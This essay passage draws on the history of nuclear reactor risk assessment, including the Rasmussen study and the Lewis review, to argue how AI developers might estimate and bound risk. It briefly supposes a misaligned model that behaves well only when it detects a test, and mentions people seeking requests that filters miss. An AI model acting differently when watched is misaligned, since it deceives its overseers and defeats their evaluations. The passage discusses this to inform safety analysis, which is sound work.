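The hardest difference to overcome may be that other industries mostly estimated the risk of accidents, while AI developers also face adversaries. Past failure rates help predict when a pump will fail, but they are a poor guide to an opponent who adapts. Someone seeking a weapon will look for requests that the filters miss, and a misaligned model might behave well only when it detects a test. Nuclear regulators faced a milder form of this problem. Their advisory committee listed sabotage, along with earthquakes, among the reasons nobody could show with high confidence that the chance of a core melt was far below one in 10,000.

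People who want numbers for AI can fairly reply that nuclear analysts also began with poor data. Experts in the 1950s called accident probabilities unknowable. General Electric spent a decade trying to calculate them, and its staff admitted in 1964 that they had failed. When Rasmussen warned in 1972 that his results might be quite inaccurate, a senior official thought they might have to learn by trying. The 1975 study then showed which data were missing. After the Lewis review, the NRC and others began research on earthquakes, fires and human error, and much of it might have started later if nobody had attempted the calculation.

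This reply supports attempting the analysis more strongly than it supports publicizing the total. Comparisons within a single system, such as the importance of small leaks relative to large ones, were the most useful early numbers. Rasmussen's team also found that a faulty arrangement of check valves contributed most to the risk of a core melt in one type of reactor, and operators of the affected plants fixed it. Engineers could not use the comparisons with meteors to decide what to repair, and those comparisons caused the most trouble.

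An AI developer could learn in the same way by asking which safeguard's failure would raise the estimated risk the most. The industry would also learn faster if companies kept a shared record of safeguard failures, since no single company has enough of them to estimate a rate.

For cases with too little data, the Lewis group advised analysts to keep mapping how accidents could unfold and to state the limits of their knowledge, "without pressure to quantify (other than bounding) that which is unquantifiable." This advice also suits AI fairly well. For misalignment, it suggests giving an upper bound rather than a best estimate.
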